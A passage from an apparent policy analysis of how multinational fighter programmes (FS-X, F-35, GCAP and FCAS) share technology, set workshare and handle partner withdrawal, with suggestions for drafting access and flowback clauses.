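The development estimate rose by about 70 percent between 1987 and 1990, from $1.1 billion to $1.9 billion. The earlier figure came largely from a General Dynamics marketing proposal, which assumed two prototypes instead of six and few changes to the airframe. Because American firms were entitled to a percentage of the budget, their expected income rose with it. Lockheed, General Electric and Allied Signal were due to receive about 90 percent of the American share. If Japan built all 130 planned aircraft, production would bring in another $4.1 billion, of which royalties and licence fees would make up only about 5 percent.

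The reports contain only one clear use of Japanese technology, a modest one. Lockheed combined tooling techniques from the FS-X with its own processes to make a composite bulkhead, an internal wall of an airframe, for tests in the programme that led to the F-35. Lockheed said the techniques had helped reduce manufacturing costs.

American firms made little use of the rest, partly because nobody was responsible for finding uses for it. The Air Force sent its first radar report to ten companies and did little to follow up. One copy went to a small branch office, addressed to an employee who had retired several months earlier. That company, which was then discussing a joint venture in radar modules with the Japanese manufacturer, received the report only after GAO asked what had happened. In May 1993 the Pentagon planned to put Japanese data into a technical database for its contractors, but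 a year later it contained none.

Lockheed could not evaluate all the technology alone, because it did not know what its competitors could already do. There was also no obvious aircraft to put the technology in, since F-16 production was winding down and officials did not expect the F-22 to benefit. GAO recommended a task force of outside experts, but the Pentagon did not want to spend more on evaluation before Japan had fully developed and tested the technologies. Officials also said that some American engineers were sceptical of anything invented abroad.

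### Whether the terms weakened Japan's commitment

If flowback and the withheld code had badly damaged Japan's commitment, Japan would probably have bought fewer aircraft, used less American technology or avoided working with the United States again. The evidence differs for each of these outcomes.

Japan's purchases are the weakest evidence of damage. Japan kept paying as costs rose, and in 1995 its cabinet approved 130 aircraft at an average of about $80 million each. In July 1996 it signed a production agreement with flowback terms similar to those it had worked under for more than seven years. It had spent heavily by then, so lock-in may have contributed. Japan bought 94 production aircraft, 28 percent fewer than the cabinet had approved.

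Cost explains the shorter production run better than flowback does. GAO estimated in 1990 that developing and building 130 FS-Xs would cost Japan about twice as much as buying F-16s. In 1995 American officials said that higher costs, a serious technical failure, a crash or a change in Japanese defence policy might stop production, but they did not mention flowback. If Japan had objected mainly to the flowback terms, it would also have had more reason to leave before signing the production agreement than to cut the order years later.

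There is stronger evidence that restrictions on access led Japan to choose domestic suppliers. In 1991 Japan asked for licences for its companies to build various parts of the aircraft. The United States allowed full or partial licensed production of 22 items and offered another 74 only as finished products. Japan then chose American suppliers for 19 of the 22 (86 percent) but only 48 of the 74 (65 percent). The Japanese chairman of the steering committee told the Pentagon that the restrictions were one factor in choosing some Japanese firms. The two groups contained different equipment, however, so the restrictions may not account for the whole gap.

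Japan's industrial ambitions are the main rival explanation. Its defence agency and companies had wanted a domestic fighter from the start, and redesigning the F-16 let them justify using more Japanese parts. Japanese firms supplied over half of the main components. They would probably have sought much of this work under any terms, but the flowback rule gave them another reason to seek it. A firm that improved an American part had to give the improvement away, while one that started afresh had a chance of keeping its design. In the contribution formula, starting afresh would raise the share k that the partner keeps, so a firm might choose it even if improving the American part were cheaper.

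The United States protected the F-16's flight control code by refusing Japan access to it, but Japanese engineers then wrote their own and gained practice in the skill that the United States had hoped to protect. Air Force officials feared that Japan lacked the experience to write the software and might delay the aircraft or even lose the Japanese government's support for it. In October 1993 they offered to test the software on American aircraft, but Japanese officials reportedly said that they did not need the help. The first prototype flew in 1995, about two years later than originally planned, but GAO had already reported that delay in 1992, so the software was probably not the main cause. Japanese officials also said that writing it would add little to the total cost. By 1997 American officials thought the software was the most likely of the four newly reclassified items to merit a visit.

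American programme officials made the clearest statement about Japan's willingness to cooperate again. They told GAO that disagreements within the US government had caused delays and awkward changes of position, which created ill will and made Japan very cautious about other joint defence programmes. The officials were Americans describing Japanese attitudes, and they blamed the disagreements in Washington, not flowback. Japan later chose Britain and Italy as partners for its next fighter, which is consistent with that caution, but the choice came more than 25 years after the 1989 dispute and had other causes.

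The terms therefore seem to have had little effect on whether Japan stayed, but some effect on how much American technology it used and how freely it shared its own. A drafter could have avoided several of these problems without giving up flowback.

### Drafting a better flowback clause

Partners should agree in advance which items are derived. The FS-X had a baseline list of 256 components, so negotiators could have assigned each one a category before work began. The two governments did something similar for workshare in 1996. During development, the American share had moved with the exchange rate, falling from 42.4 to 40.7 percent in a year. For production, the governments listed the items that American firms would make and valued them at a fixed 110 yen to the dollar. GAO objected that nobody would then check whether American firms received 40 percent, but the list at least settled which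 items they would make.

No list can cover inventions that nobody foresees, so the agreement also needs a single test for new items. One possible test is whether the partner could have developed the item in the time available without the data it received. The supplier should record what it sends and which components the data concern, so that officials don't have to reconstruct the history from export licences years later. The rules should also be in one document. The FS-X had nine agreements besides the memorandum, and American officials found parts of them contradictory and nearly impossible to interpret.

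The two governments should appoint a referee for disputed items, perhaps an engineer acceptable to both, who would see both sides' data in confidence and decide within, say, 90 days. In the meantime the partner would deposit its data with the referee instead of sending it to the supplier or holding it back. Governments may not accept a binding decision from an outsider on military technology, but they might agree that the referee's decision takes effect unless both chairmen of the steering committee reject it. That would at least prevent one side from winning by delay.

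Flowback terms should require payment for non-derived items and settle how to set the price before anyone knows which items will be valuable. The FS-X agreements left the price to later negotiation, so American firms could not tell what a licence would cost. The agreement could also reduce the fee in proportion to the American contribution. If the referee decided that American data had contributed a tenth of the cockpit display, the United States would pay nine-tenths of the normal licence fee. The two sides would then have less to gain from arguing over whether an item was derived, and a Japanese firm would have less reason to avoid American technology altogether.

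The agreement should require the supplier to name a user for each item that flows back. The user would be a company or laboratory with the money and a project to use the item, and the agreement would state whether that user may pass the data to other firms. If the supplier named nobody within two years, its right to the item would lapse. The United States would have lost very little under this rule in the case of the FS-X, since American firms used so little of what they received. Japanese companies would have kept control of technology that nobody in the United States had asked for. Because a lapsed item might turn out to be useful later, the supplier could keep an option to buy a licence at the agreed price.

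## Granting graded access under a lead state: the F-35

Japan funded and led the FS-X, whereas the United States led the F-35 programme, paid most of the bill and sold graded access to eight other governments. Governments that paid more towards development received more influence. In 1994 the Defense Science Board had advised the Pentagon against such a programme, recommending that it design the next fighter with export customers in mind but give foreign governments only a limited part in developing it. According to Di Domenico, the board thought that co-development would make success less likely and that earlier attempts had produced "expense and bad feelings".

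### What each level bought

The Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress, lists three levels of membership, set by how much each government contributed.

| Level | Members | Paid towards development |
|---|---|---|
| I | Britain | About $2 billion |
| II | Italy, Netherlands | About $1 billion and $800 million |
| III | Australia, Canada, Denmark, Norway, Turkey | Roughly $110 million to $175 million each |

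Together the eight partners paid about $4.5 billion, or 15 percent of the cost of the development phase, which Di Domenico puts at $30 billion. Britain alone paid about 7 percent. In return it helped set the aircraft's requirements and sat on the team that chose Lockheed Martin's design over Boeing's in October 2001. It could also place 30 people in the programme and would be the first partner to choose its delivery dates. Italy paid half as much as Britain and got ten posts. It had little influence over the aircraft's capabilities, except where its own version had to fill a gap that Italy had identified.

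Britain's influence probably owed as much to timing as to money. Britain joined in 1995, while the requirements were still open. The other seven partners joined after the Pentagon had picked a design, and a government that joined in 2002 could not have bought the same influence, however much it contributed.

The partners' representatives worked both for the American programme director and for their own ministries. They attended programme reviews but could not see anything that US disclosure policy withheld from their country. A higher partnership level therefore gave a country more seats and an earlier place in the queue, but did not exempt it from the disclosure rules. American officials already expected those rules to cause trouble. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *A Strike Fighter for the Future* (2002), they thought the biggest export issue would be how much stealth, sensor-fusion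 software and access to American combat networks to release.

The payment for a level did not depend on how many aircraft a partner bought. Britain planned to buy 150, so its $2 billion payment would have added about $13 million per aircraft to an expected price of $45 million to $50 million. By the end of 2025 it had ordered only 48, so the payment came to about $42 million per aircraft.

### Winning work by competition

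Three American contractors, Lockheed Martin, Northrop Grumman and Pratt & Whitney, chose their suppliers on price and performance, and a country's level did not entitle it to a share of the work. According to openparliament.ca, a witness read section 7.6 of the 2006 production memorandum to Canadian members of parliament: "No requirement will be imposed by any Participant for work sharing". Canada therefore could not demand offsets.

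Britain nevertheless had something close to a fixed share. When Lockheed Martin won the contest, it had already assigned 12 percent of the work to BAE Systems, a British member of its team. The other partners' firms had to bid for work, though some did well. By 2006 Italy expected to build half of the wings.

Joining the F-35 programme cost the Netherlands more than waiting and buying the finished aircraft, according to the Netherlands Court of Audit's *Cofinancing agreement between the Dutch state and Dutch aerospace companies*. The government joined for the orders and jobs, and it required the companies that won orders to pay back a percentage of their turnover to cover part of the extra cost. Because these repayments depended on continuing orders, they gave the state a reason to stay in the programme.

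Chace reports that estimates from the start of development put partners' returns at $5 to $40 of revenue for every dollar invested, excluding sales to countries outside the programme. If companies kept a tenth of that revenue as profit, they would earn between 50 cents and $4 for each dollar their government had paid. At the lower end, a partner would have to count wages, skills or the aircraft itself to justify its investment.

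Competition also made some partners less certain to stay. Di Domenico wrote in February 2006 that at least one partner was considering a smaller role or withdrawal before the production memorandum because of the work it had received. The programme made an exception to the best-value rule for one partner, which suggests that managers took such threats seriously.

### The 2006 production memorandum

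The governments negotiated the memorandum on production, sustainment and follow-on development in 2006, but its terms were hard for outsiders to judge. That October, the Dutch defence ministry told parliament that it did not want to publish the provisions while other partners were still deciding (Ministerie van Defensie, *Behoeftestelling vervanging F-16*, 2006). It released the document in February 2011, after a request under the Dutch freedom of information law. The ministry's *Wob-verzoek JSF* (2011) lists the memorandum alongside answers to members of parliament about Dutch sovereignty over the use of the aircraft, so Britain was not the only partner concerned about sovereignty.

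The financial terms at first protected the smaller members. The Netherlands Court of Audit's *The Dutch financial contributions to the JSF programme* reports that the memorandum capped the Dutch contribution at €359 million in 2006 prices and left the United States to pay for overruns. Such a cap matters to a country like Norway, whose defence budget Chace puts at about 1 percent of America's. But after some partners came close to their ceilings, the members raised them in a new version of the memorandum, according to a Dutch parliamentary paper in the Officiële bekendmakingen, the government's official record. The largest increase was for follow-on development, so partners were paying more to upgrade aircraft already in production, while the United States controlled the upgrades.

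The F-35 program's rules on information probably resemble those of the 2009 soldier-equipment memorandum. If so, the partners gained less from their right to foreground information than they might appear to have, because much of the stealth and sensor technology they wanted came from earlier American work.

### Britain's demand for operational sovereignty

Britain wanted to be able to maintain the F-35, modify it and use it in combat without asking Washington, which its ministers called operational sovereignty. To do this, it needed software and design data that the United States was reluctant to release. In March 2006 Lord Drayson, the minister for defence procurement, told a US Senate committee that Britain could not buy the aircraft without the technology to operate it independently.

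Britain's threat to leave was only partly convincing. Drayson spoke of a "Plan B", and DefenceTalk said the likely candidates were a carrier version of the Eurofighter Typhoon, which nobody had yet developed, and the French Rafale, which already flew from a carrier. With either, Britain would have lost much of the return on its $2 billion investment and endangered BAE's share of the work. The United States also had much to lose, since Britain had paid more than any other partner and planned to buy 150 aircraft.

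In May 2006 President George W. Bush and Prime Minister Tony Blair announced that Britain would be able to operate, upgrade, employ and maintain the F-35 in a way that preserved its operational sovereignty. Drayson signed the production memorandum in Washington on 12 December, but said the same day that it was right to have a Plan B. Aviation International News had reported that the programme was planning separate annexes for individual countries, so partners may have received different assurances under the same memorandum.

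The settlement did not give Britain the source code. In November 2009 Jon Schreiber, who ran the programme's international affairs, told Reuters that the United States would not give the code to any partner, including Britain. An American facility would write and distribute software changes. Britain had obtained a promise about what its aircraft would be able to do, but not the means to secure those capabilities itself if the United States changed its mind.

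The partners did gain some control over mission data files, which the aircraft uses to recognise radars and other threats. Britain and Australia prepare theirs at a shared laboratory on Eglin Air Force Base in Florida. They can decide what to put in the files without waiting for new aircraft software, but they do the work on an American base and the files have to work with American code.

Britain does not own the F-35's source code, so it depends on the international programme to add new weapons to the jet. Britain's National Audit Office reported in July 2025 that British F-35s would not carry Meteor, a European air-to-air missile, or the British Spear 3 missile until the early 2030s. It attributed the delay partly to the low priority the programme had given Meteor. If Britain had owned the code, it could have decided for itself which weapon to add first, though it would still have needed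 to test them and might have been late anyway.

### Israel's separate systems

Israel got more freedom to modify its F-35s than Britain did, although it never paid for a partnership level. Defense Industry Daily lists Israel with Singapore as a "Security Cooperation Partner", and Israel bought its aircraft through US foreign military sales, largely with American military aid. Its version, the F-35I, carries Israeli weapons, command-and-control systems and electronic warfare equipment. Israel also does much of its own heavy maintenance and has an aircraft built specially for testing.

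Israel did not receive the main source code either. Its equipment connects to the American software through agreed interfaces, so engineers can change the Israeli part without rewriting the rest. This may be the most useful feature of the F-35 programme for a drafter, because a lead state that will not release its code can still define an interface and let the partner build on its own side of it.

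The difference between the two countries is hard to explain by what they paid. Israel had an electronics industry able to supply the equipment, a specific list of demands and strong political support in Washington. It also dealt with the United States as a separate customer, whereas Britain's upgrades competed with everyone else's. Britain's $2 billion gave it influence over the common aircraft but was a poor way to obtain changes that only Britain wanted.

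### Turkey's removal

Turkey signed the production memorandum in January 2007. Lockheed Martin's *Turkey Joins F-35 Program's Production and Sustainment Phase* (2007) estimated that Turkish industry could compete for up to $10 billion of work over 30 years. In July 2019 Turkey received the Russian S-400 air defence system. American officials feared that Russia could use the system to learn how to detect the F-35, and within a week the United States announced Turkey's removal from the programme.

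Turkey lost the 100 aircraft it had planned to buy. Ellen Lord, then the Pentagon's head of acquisition, said that Turkish companies made more than 900 parts and would lose over $9 billion in expected work. She put the American cost of moving production elsewhere at $500 million to $600 million. The Turkish loss is at least 15 times the American cost, but it is revenue over decades, while the American cost is spending over a few years. The Pentagon had aimed to stop using Turkish suppliers by March 2020 but kept buying some of their parts after that date.

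Workshare can serve as what Oliver Williamson called a hostage, because a lead state that expels a partner loses its suppliers. Turkey's workshare was not valuable enough to prevent its removal. The United States could replace the parts for a small sum relative to a programme worth hundreds of billions of dollars, and it believed that the aircraft's stealth was at risk. To deter removal, a partner would have to make something that takes many years to replace, and the lead state would probably avoid giving it such work for that reason.

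Turkey's removal should have made the other partners less confident that their access would last. The effect was perhaps small, because Turkey had ignored repeated warnings about a purchase from Russia that none of the others was considering.

### Dependence on updates, data and parts

When the United States suspended military aid to Ukraine and stopped sharing some intelligence with it in March 2025, European politicians and commentators asked whether the F-35 had a "kill switch" that would let Washington disable it remotely. The programme office said it did not.

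A government could lose the use of its F-35s if the United States stopped sending software updates and parts. The aircraft could still fly at first. Over the following months, crews would take parts from some jets to repair others, and the mission data would become outdated as opponents changed their radars. A country with its own stock of parts and a domestic data laboratory could keep its jets in use for longer, but few partners have both.

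Sharing parts also limits a partner's foreign policy. Operators draw spares from a common pool that the programme manages. When Britain suspended about 30 arms export licences for Israel in September 2024, it exempted F-35 parts going into the pool, saying it could not block deliveries to one operator without disrupting the whole fleet. A partner may therefore be unable to apply its own third-party transfer rules to parts it makes.

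The debate affected political speeches more than orders. In March 2025 Canada began reviewing its planned purchase of 88 aircraft, having committed money for only the first 16. Denmark announced in October 2025 that it would buy 16 more, for a total of 43, despite its dispute with President Trump over Greenland. Britain said in June 2025 that it would buy 12 of the version the US Air Force flies, but these were part of purchases it had already planned. None of the seven remaining partners had cancelled its order by the end of 2025.

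Countries outside the partnership were more reluctant to buy the F-35. Spain dropped it from its options in August 2025 in favour of European aircraft. In December, Switzerland decided to buy fewer than the 36 it had planned, but this was because of a price increase, so it is weak evidence of concern about dependence.

### What held the partners in

Price explains little about why the partners stayed. In 2002 the simplest version was expected to cost about $40 million in 2001 dollars, or nearly $60 million in 2019 dollars, but a 2019 contract set the price at just under $80 million. Partners accepted the increase, although a larger shared production run probably made the aircraft cheaper than any comparable fighter they could have developed alone.

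Development spending also does little to explain why the Level III members stayed in the programme. Canada's contribution of roughly $150 million was tiny compared with the cost of 88 fighters, and the country was still considering alternatives more than two decades later. Leaving becomes much harder once a country has trained pilots, adapted its bases and retired its old aircraft. Norway had received all 52 of its F-35s by 2025, so withdrawing would have meant replacing its entire fighter force.

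Industrial work mattered most before the 2006 memorandum, when at least one partner was threatening to leave over it. It still gave governments a reason to stay later, but it doesn't explain why Denmark ordered more aircraft during a dispute with the United States. Denmark already flew the F-35, and no European manufacturer sold a stealth fighter. The most likely explanation is that partners wanted a stealth fighter that could fight alongside American forces and couldn't buy one elsewhere.

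The F-35 partners accepted strict limits on access. The United States kept its source code and lost no partner except Turkey, which it expelled. Looser limits might have made Turkey's removal more dangerous, since a partner with the full design could have taken it along. But restricting what allied governments see does not prevent theft from US contractors. In 2016 a Chinese businessman, Su Bin, pleaded guilty in an American court to helping hackers steal military aircraft data from those contractors, including files on the F-35.

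The partners' staying in the programme is also weak evidence that they found the terms acceptable, because they had no comparable aircraft to choose instead. Britain and Italy, the two largest contributors after the United States, have kept their F-35s but have since joined Japan in GCAP, a programme to build their next fighter without an American lead.

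## Granting equal access among partners: GCAP and FCAS

Two groups of countries recently tried to build a fighter without one partner dominating. Britain, Italy and Japan launched the Global Combat Air Programme (GCAP) in December 2022 and want the first aircraft in 2035. France and Germany launched the Future Combat Air System (FCAS) in 2017, and Spain joined two years later. They hoped to have their fighter in service by 2040, but France and Germany abandoned the fighter in June 2026 because the companies designing it, Dassault and Airbus, could not agree on who would lead and who could see whose technology. GCAP awarded a £4.6 billion design contract the next month.

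### Equal access in the GCAP treaty

The three GCAP governments signed their founding treaty, the *Convention on the Establishment of the Global Combat Air Programme* (Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office, 2024), in Tokyo on 14 December 2023. The treaty makes the members equal mainly in how they make decisions, and does not require equal payments. Each appoints the same number of representatives to a steering committee, whose chair rotates, and all three must agree before a new member can join or the treaty can change. The chief executive and directors of the agency that runs the programme must come from different countries.

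The right to information is more limited. Under Article 5, members support the transfer to one another of items and information "generated within the GCAP", which means foreground information. If Japanese engineers found a better way to cool the radar while working on GCAP, Britain could ask for the data under Article 5. If they had already found it while working on the F-2, Article 5 would not apply, and no other article obliges Japan to disclose it. Even for foreground information, members need to support transfers only as far as their laws and security interests allow.

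The treaty has no article on intellectual property, and 15 of its 67 articles leave details to further arrangements between the governments. Anyone judging a member's access would need to read those arrangements too, since they may add rights to background information that are missing from the treaty.

Japan made freedom of modification a condition for its next fighter. The Institute of Geoeconomics' *What the trilateral fighter jet program means for Japan* describes this as the freedom to repair and update the aircraft on Japan's own judgement. The treaty does not use the phrase, though its preamble mentions "national sovereignty and freedom of action". Article 12 lets the agency place contracts that only one or two members want, so Japan could ask for a Japanese missile on its own aircraft without persuading Britain and Italy to buy it. Britain, by contrast, has to wait for the F-35 programme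 to add Meteor. But Japan would still be ordering the change through the agency. To make the change itself, Japan would need the source code, the design data and a company that knew how to use them.

### How GIGO and Edgewing divide authority

The treaty set up the GCAP International Government Organisation (GIGO), which acts as the customer and consists of a steering committee and an agency. The committee sets the requirements, and the agency turns them into contracts and supervises the companies.

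Edgewing, a joint company, designs the aircraft. BAE Systems, Leonardo and Japan Aircraft Industrial Enhancement launched it in June 2025, and it shares a headquarters with GIGO in Reading, according to the Italian Ministry of Defence (2025). Aviacionline's *GCAP* reports that the three shareholders agreed to hold a third each. Edgewing is also the design authority, so it is responsible for the whole design and approves changes to it. Army Recognition says the company is expected to remain responsible for the aircraft beyond 2070. GIGO signed the £4.6 billion contract with Edgewing on 3 July 2026, and Japan's Ministry of Defense's *Signing of a Contract between the Global Combat Air Programme (GCAP) International* (2026) says it runs until the end of 2027, so spending under the contract averages about £3 billion a year.

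If Leonardo wants to move a fuel tank and BAE objects, they have to settle the matter inside Edgewing, which they jointly own, and neither can claim the final word as the lead firm. If the aircraft then can't meet one of its requirements, the agency proposes a solution to the steering committee. Equal shareholdings alone do not determine who prevails when the shareholders disagree, so a drafter would also need to look at Edgewing's voting rules.

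Companies have better remedies than governments do. GIGO's contracts should contain an arbitration clause whenever possible, so a supplier in a payment dispute may get a binding ruling. Governments that disagree about the treaty can only consult each other, like the parties to the 2009 soldier-equipment memorandum. If Britain refused to release foreground information on security grounds, Italy could not ask a neutral party to decide whether the refusal was justified.

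A member that wants to leave must first consult the others. Its withdrawal normally takes effect 12 months after written notice, about twice the 180 days in the soldier-equipment memorandum. It must meet its commitments until then and keep protecting sensitive information afterwards. The treaty does not settle whether a former member may keep using the technology it helped create, which would matter a great deal to a country that left to build its own aircraft.

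### Approving exports

Exports matter to GCAP because a longer production run spreads development costs over more aircraft. Article 50 requires each member to support another's wish to export, as far as its laws and security interests allow. A member with concerns about a buyer must start high-level consultations "without undue delay", but the article sets no deadline for ending them. It neither gives the worried member an explicit veto nor allows the others to go ahead without that member. The agency also runs a common mechanism for handling exports, but the governments left its details to a further arrangement.

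National export rules may decide more cases than the treaty does. In March 2024 Japan's Cabinet Secretariat published a decision on sending complete GCAP aircraft from Japan to countries outside the programme. The cabinet would have to approve each case, in addition to discussions among four ministers in the National Security Council. This was a large step for a country whose export rules had kept Mitsubishi Electric from selling radar modules to American firms during the FS-X programme. However, a buyer could not know in advance whether Japan would agree.

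### Why Japan chose Britain and Italy

The evidence that American restrictions drove Japan towards GCAP is mixed. The Institute of Geoeconomics links Japan's demand for autonomy to its experience with the F-2 and to its importing F-35s through US military sales instead of building them under licence. But in December 2020 Japan selected an American company, Lockheed Martin, as a candidate to help integrate its next fighter, and a year later its defence ministry still planned to continue the talks. The Japanese defence ministry's *Global Combat Air Programme* says the United States supports the cooperation with Britain and Italy, and lists a December 2022 joint statement on the fighter by the American and Japanese defence departments.

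Press accounts blame the restrictions more directly. Forces News' *The GCAP project currently involves the UK, Italy and Japan* calls the programme an effort to build a fighter free of the operational restrictions that often come with American equipment, but this is the outlet's description rather than a Japanese statement. The strongest claim comes from one unnamed Japanese official in Air Power Asia's *F-35 Restrictions Pushed Tokyo Toward 6th-Gen Fighter Jet as GCAP Offered Unlimited* (2026), a blog post whose headline says GCAP offered unlimited access. The treaty does not offer unlimited access, so the official or the blog was probably exaggerating.

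Japan also had other reasons to join. It needed a replacement for the F-2 from about 2035, Britain and Italy wanted an aircraft at around the same time, and all three could save money by sharing costs. Japan still plans to fly F-35s alongside the new fighter. The restrictions therefore seem to have shaped what Japan demanded from a partner, but there is much less evidence that they determined which partner it chose.

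### Italy's complaint about British technology

In April 2025 Guido Crosetto, Italy's defence minister, told Reuters that Britain was not fully sharing its technology with Italy and Japan. Amante and Balmer reported that he wanted Britain to bring down the "barriers of selfishness" and said nobody in the programme could now be considered first or second class. In his view, Italy had removed all of its own barriers and Japan almost all. Forces News pointed out that he did not specify what Britain was holding back.

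He was still dissatisfied in January 2026, when he told Defense News (2026) that British secrecy was "madness" and a "huge favor to the Russians and the Chinese". That July, the three governments issued a joint statement with Canada that affirmed their commitment to openness but did not address his complaint.

Crosetto probably meant technology that Britain had before GCAP, since he criticised partners who want to "defend old legacies". If so, the treaty gives him little support. In the Italian Ministry of Defence's *Minister Crosetto on official visit to London*, he had said that GCAP relies on "equal participation in financial, industrial and technological terms", a much broader standard than Article 5. Britain and Italy could therefore disagree about whether Britain was keeping the agreement. Some of the knowledge may also have come from the F-35 programme, in which case Britain would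 need American consent to share it.

He may also have been bargaining for more of the work for Italy, which a public complaint about secrecy could help secure. During the same London visit he asked for a clear picture of "technology and work-share". There is no sign that the dispute has made Italy less willing to pay, since it joined in awarding the July 2026 contract. It could still be withholding some of its own technology.

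### What Canada can see as an observer

Canada became GCAP's first observer on 21 July 2026. The UK government's *Quadrilateral Joint Statement on Canada becoming an Observer to GCAP* says that Canada will learn more about the programme's governance, capabilities, industrial framework and security requirements. The list does not mention design data or source code. Canada gets "privileged access" but no part in decisions, according to the UK government's *Canada joins next-generation fighter jet programme as first Observer Nation*.

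Canada's defence department told the Canadian Press, in a report carried by CJME, that observer status costs nothing but full membership would have "resource implications". Chomsky's *Canada seeks observer role in GCAP fighter program as Ottawa explores future* quotes a policy that describes observers as countries that receive information so they can consider manufacturing, buying or helping to develop the aircraft later.

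In the joining formula, an observer can improve its estimate of v, the value of access, before it pays c. Canada also gains some leverage with the United States, because it was already reviewing its F-35 order and can now study an alternative. GCAP's members gain a possible customer while giving away little that Canada could use if it decided not to join. But they risk disappointing Canada, since a government may learn only during membership talks that the technology it wants is a member's background information.

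### How Dassault and Airbus fell out over FCAS

The original FCAS agreement put Dassault, which makes the French Rafale, in charge of developing the fighter and Airbus in charge of the drones that would fly with it. According to Antena 3's *Avionul european al viitorului e istorie*, the companies soon disagreed about control, access to advanced technology, intellectual property and the division of revenue. Dassault wanted to be the main manufacturer and believed it could develop a fighter "from A to Z", while Airbus wanted a more balanced partnership. Airbus represented both Germany and Spain on the fighter, so an equal split among the three countries would have left Dassault with only a third of the aircraft it was supposed to lead.

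The German broadcaster ZDF reported that Dassault refused to give Airbus patents or sensitive information. Dassault had learned to design fighters over decades, mostly before FCAS, and this background information made the company hard to replace. If the project collapsed after Dassault had shared it, Airbus engineers would still know what they had read. Airbus, too, reasonably worried that without the information it might build parts of an aircraft that it could neither fully understand nor modify for the German air force.

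Dassault's fear of creating a competitor looks justified. News of the fighter's end broke on 8 June 2026, and two days later Euronews reported the launch of a German-led consortium in *German-led fighter jet consortium launches after FCAS collapse* (2026). In *The Death of FCAS*, Julien argues from events in the months before the announcement that Germany and Airbus had planned the break and had a replacement ready, while publicly blaming the French. He writes from a strongly French point of view, and it would be sensible for a company to prepare for failure after years of fruitless talks. Still, if Dassault had shared everything, it would have faced a better-informed rival.

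Early in 2026, the head of Airbus proposed two separate versions of the aircraft, which deepened the quarrel. Chancellor Friedrich Merz and President Emmanuel Macron made a last attempt at a compromise in March. By the end, the governments had committed about €3.4 billion to the first two research phases, and no demonstrator was ready to fly. The French presidency said Germany had concluded that it could not put more pressure on the companies. The governments' power to stop paying for the fighter was not enough to make two unwilling companies design it together.

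Better access terms might not have saved FCAS. According to Fox News' *Europe's $116B fighter jet 'failure' raises fresh doubts about ability to defend* (2026), France wanted an aircraft that could carry nuclear weapons and land on a carrier, while Merz said that Germany's requirements were different and questioned whether it would need a crewed fighter. Such differences make it harder to compromise on a design, whoever owns the technology.

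A German official told Shephard Media (*FCAS future fighter jet collapse*) that work would continue on one part of the programme, the combat cloud, which is the network meant to connect aircraft and drones. This part may have been easier to keep because each country can connect its own aircraft to a shared network without showing the others how it designed them.

GCAP has not solved the problem that divided Dassault and Airbus. Both programmes made their members formally equal without settling who had to share existing technology, and Crosetto's complaint about Britain closely resembles Airbus's about Dassault. GCAP does have a jointly owned company to make design decisions, and its members agree on when they need the aircraft. But it has not yet faced many of the hardest design choices, so its survival so far is only modest evidence that its terms work.

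### Sharing background information

A drafter could grant equal access only to foreground information, as Article 5 does. This is easy to agree on because no member has to reveal anything it developed before the programme. It suits members with similar experience, who will each bring valuable knowledge and need less from the others. But a less experienced member may end up with full rights to only a small part of the aircraft.

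Equal access to everything would let each member modify the whole aircraft, but the member with the most knowledge would give up the most. It might refuse to join, as Dassault probably would have, or join and quietly withhold its best work.

As a compromise, each member could list, before signing, the background information its part of the aircraft will depend on. The others would receive a licence to use it for maintaining and modifying that aircraft, but not for designing another one. Members should also mark anything that a country outside the programme can restrict, so that Italy, for example, would learn before paying that some British data needed American approval.

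The owner could release the information in stages as the other partners commit money. In FCAS, for example, Airbus might have received interface data at the start, test results when Germany ordered aircraft, and source code when the aircraft were delivered. Dassault would have disclosed little while Germany could still leave cheaply. But Germany would have risked paying for years without receiving the source code, so it should have been able to withhold part of its payment until Dassault handed over the code.

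### One design authority or several

A single design authority can settle choices that affect the whole aircraft. Engineers can't design the parts of a stealth fighter separately, because moving a fuel tank, for example, may change the aircraft's shape, weight and radar signature. If the authority is one member's company, the other members depend on it much as the F-35 partners depend on Lockheed Martin. A jointly owned company like Edgewing reduces this dependence but may be slow to decide when its owners disagree.

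Having several authorities works better where the parts depend little on one another, as with the American drones and European ground stations in NATO's surveillance programme. The separate versions that Airbus proposed would have given each side control over its own fighter but lost much of the saving from a joint design.

A programme can also combine the two. One company would control the airframe, engines and flight software, while each member controlled equipment that connects through agreed interfaces, as Israel does on its F-35s. The agreement should state which changes a member can make alone and how quickly the central authority must check any that affect flight safety. Otherwise, a member with the right to modify its aircraft might still wait years for approval.

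### The price of late entry

Germany has been looking for another fighter since FCAS collapsed. In October 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham offered it joint development through GCAP, according to dpa-AFX's *Pistorius will schnell Klarheit über Kampfjet-Kooperation*. In early November, the German defence minister, Boris Pistorius, said he wanted to find out quickly whether all three members would accept Germany, and on what conditions.

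Italy's position is disputed. The Financial Times, citing unnamed sources, reported that Crosetto had opposed full German participation and proposed observer status instead (D'Urso 2026, *Italy Backs Germany's GCAP Full Membership Ambitions*). The Italian defence ministry called the report "entirely misleading". It confirmed that it had proposed an observer role but said this would give Germany information immediately and speed up full membership.

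Each member could lose something if Germany joined. Albeu's *Italy supports Germany joining GCAP, a fighter jet project worth more than* notes that Germany would probably want Airbus to help build the aircraft. This could reopen the division of work. Because China's military power is growing, Japan worries about missing the 2035 date. If all four countries took equal shares, each existing member's share would fall from a third to a quarter.

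They would also save money, though perhaps less than they hope. Under the rough square-root rule that Hunter and colleagues cite, going from three partners to four cuts each partner's bill from about 58 to 50 percent of the cost of a national programme, a saving of about 13 percent. But the rule assumes all four share the costs from the beginning, and a year's delay could use up much of the saving.

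A simple entry fee would equal the newcomer's share of past spending. If three members had each spent 3, for a total of 9, a fourth would pay 2.25 and each of the others would get back 0.75. This makes the payments equal but does not compensate the founders for the risk they took when the programme might have failed, so they could reasonably ask for more. In return, the newcomer should receive the foreground information created before it joined, because otherwise it would be paying for a design its engineers could not fully use.

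The founders also have to decide how much say to give Germany. Germany opposed British sales of Eurofighter aircraft to Saudi Arabia for years before dropping its objection in January 2024, so the founders may want firmer export rules before they admit it. They could let Germany buy the new aircraft and make parts without joining the steering committee, but Germany wants full membership.

How much they can charge depends on Germany's other options. At a press conference in Rome on 30 November, Merz called GCAP one of two alternatives, according to Yeni Şafak's *Merz says Germany, Italy will discuss sixth-generation fighter jet program* (2026). German media have named further development of the Gripen with Sweden's Saab as a possible second. Pistorius has also mentioned an Airbus project with other European partners, but its aircraft would not arrive until the early 2040s, according to UA.News'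 *Italy offers Germany observer status in GCAP*. He expects a decision on GCAP by the end of March 2027.

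## Protecting partners against withdrawal of access

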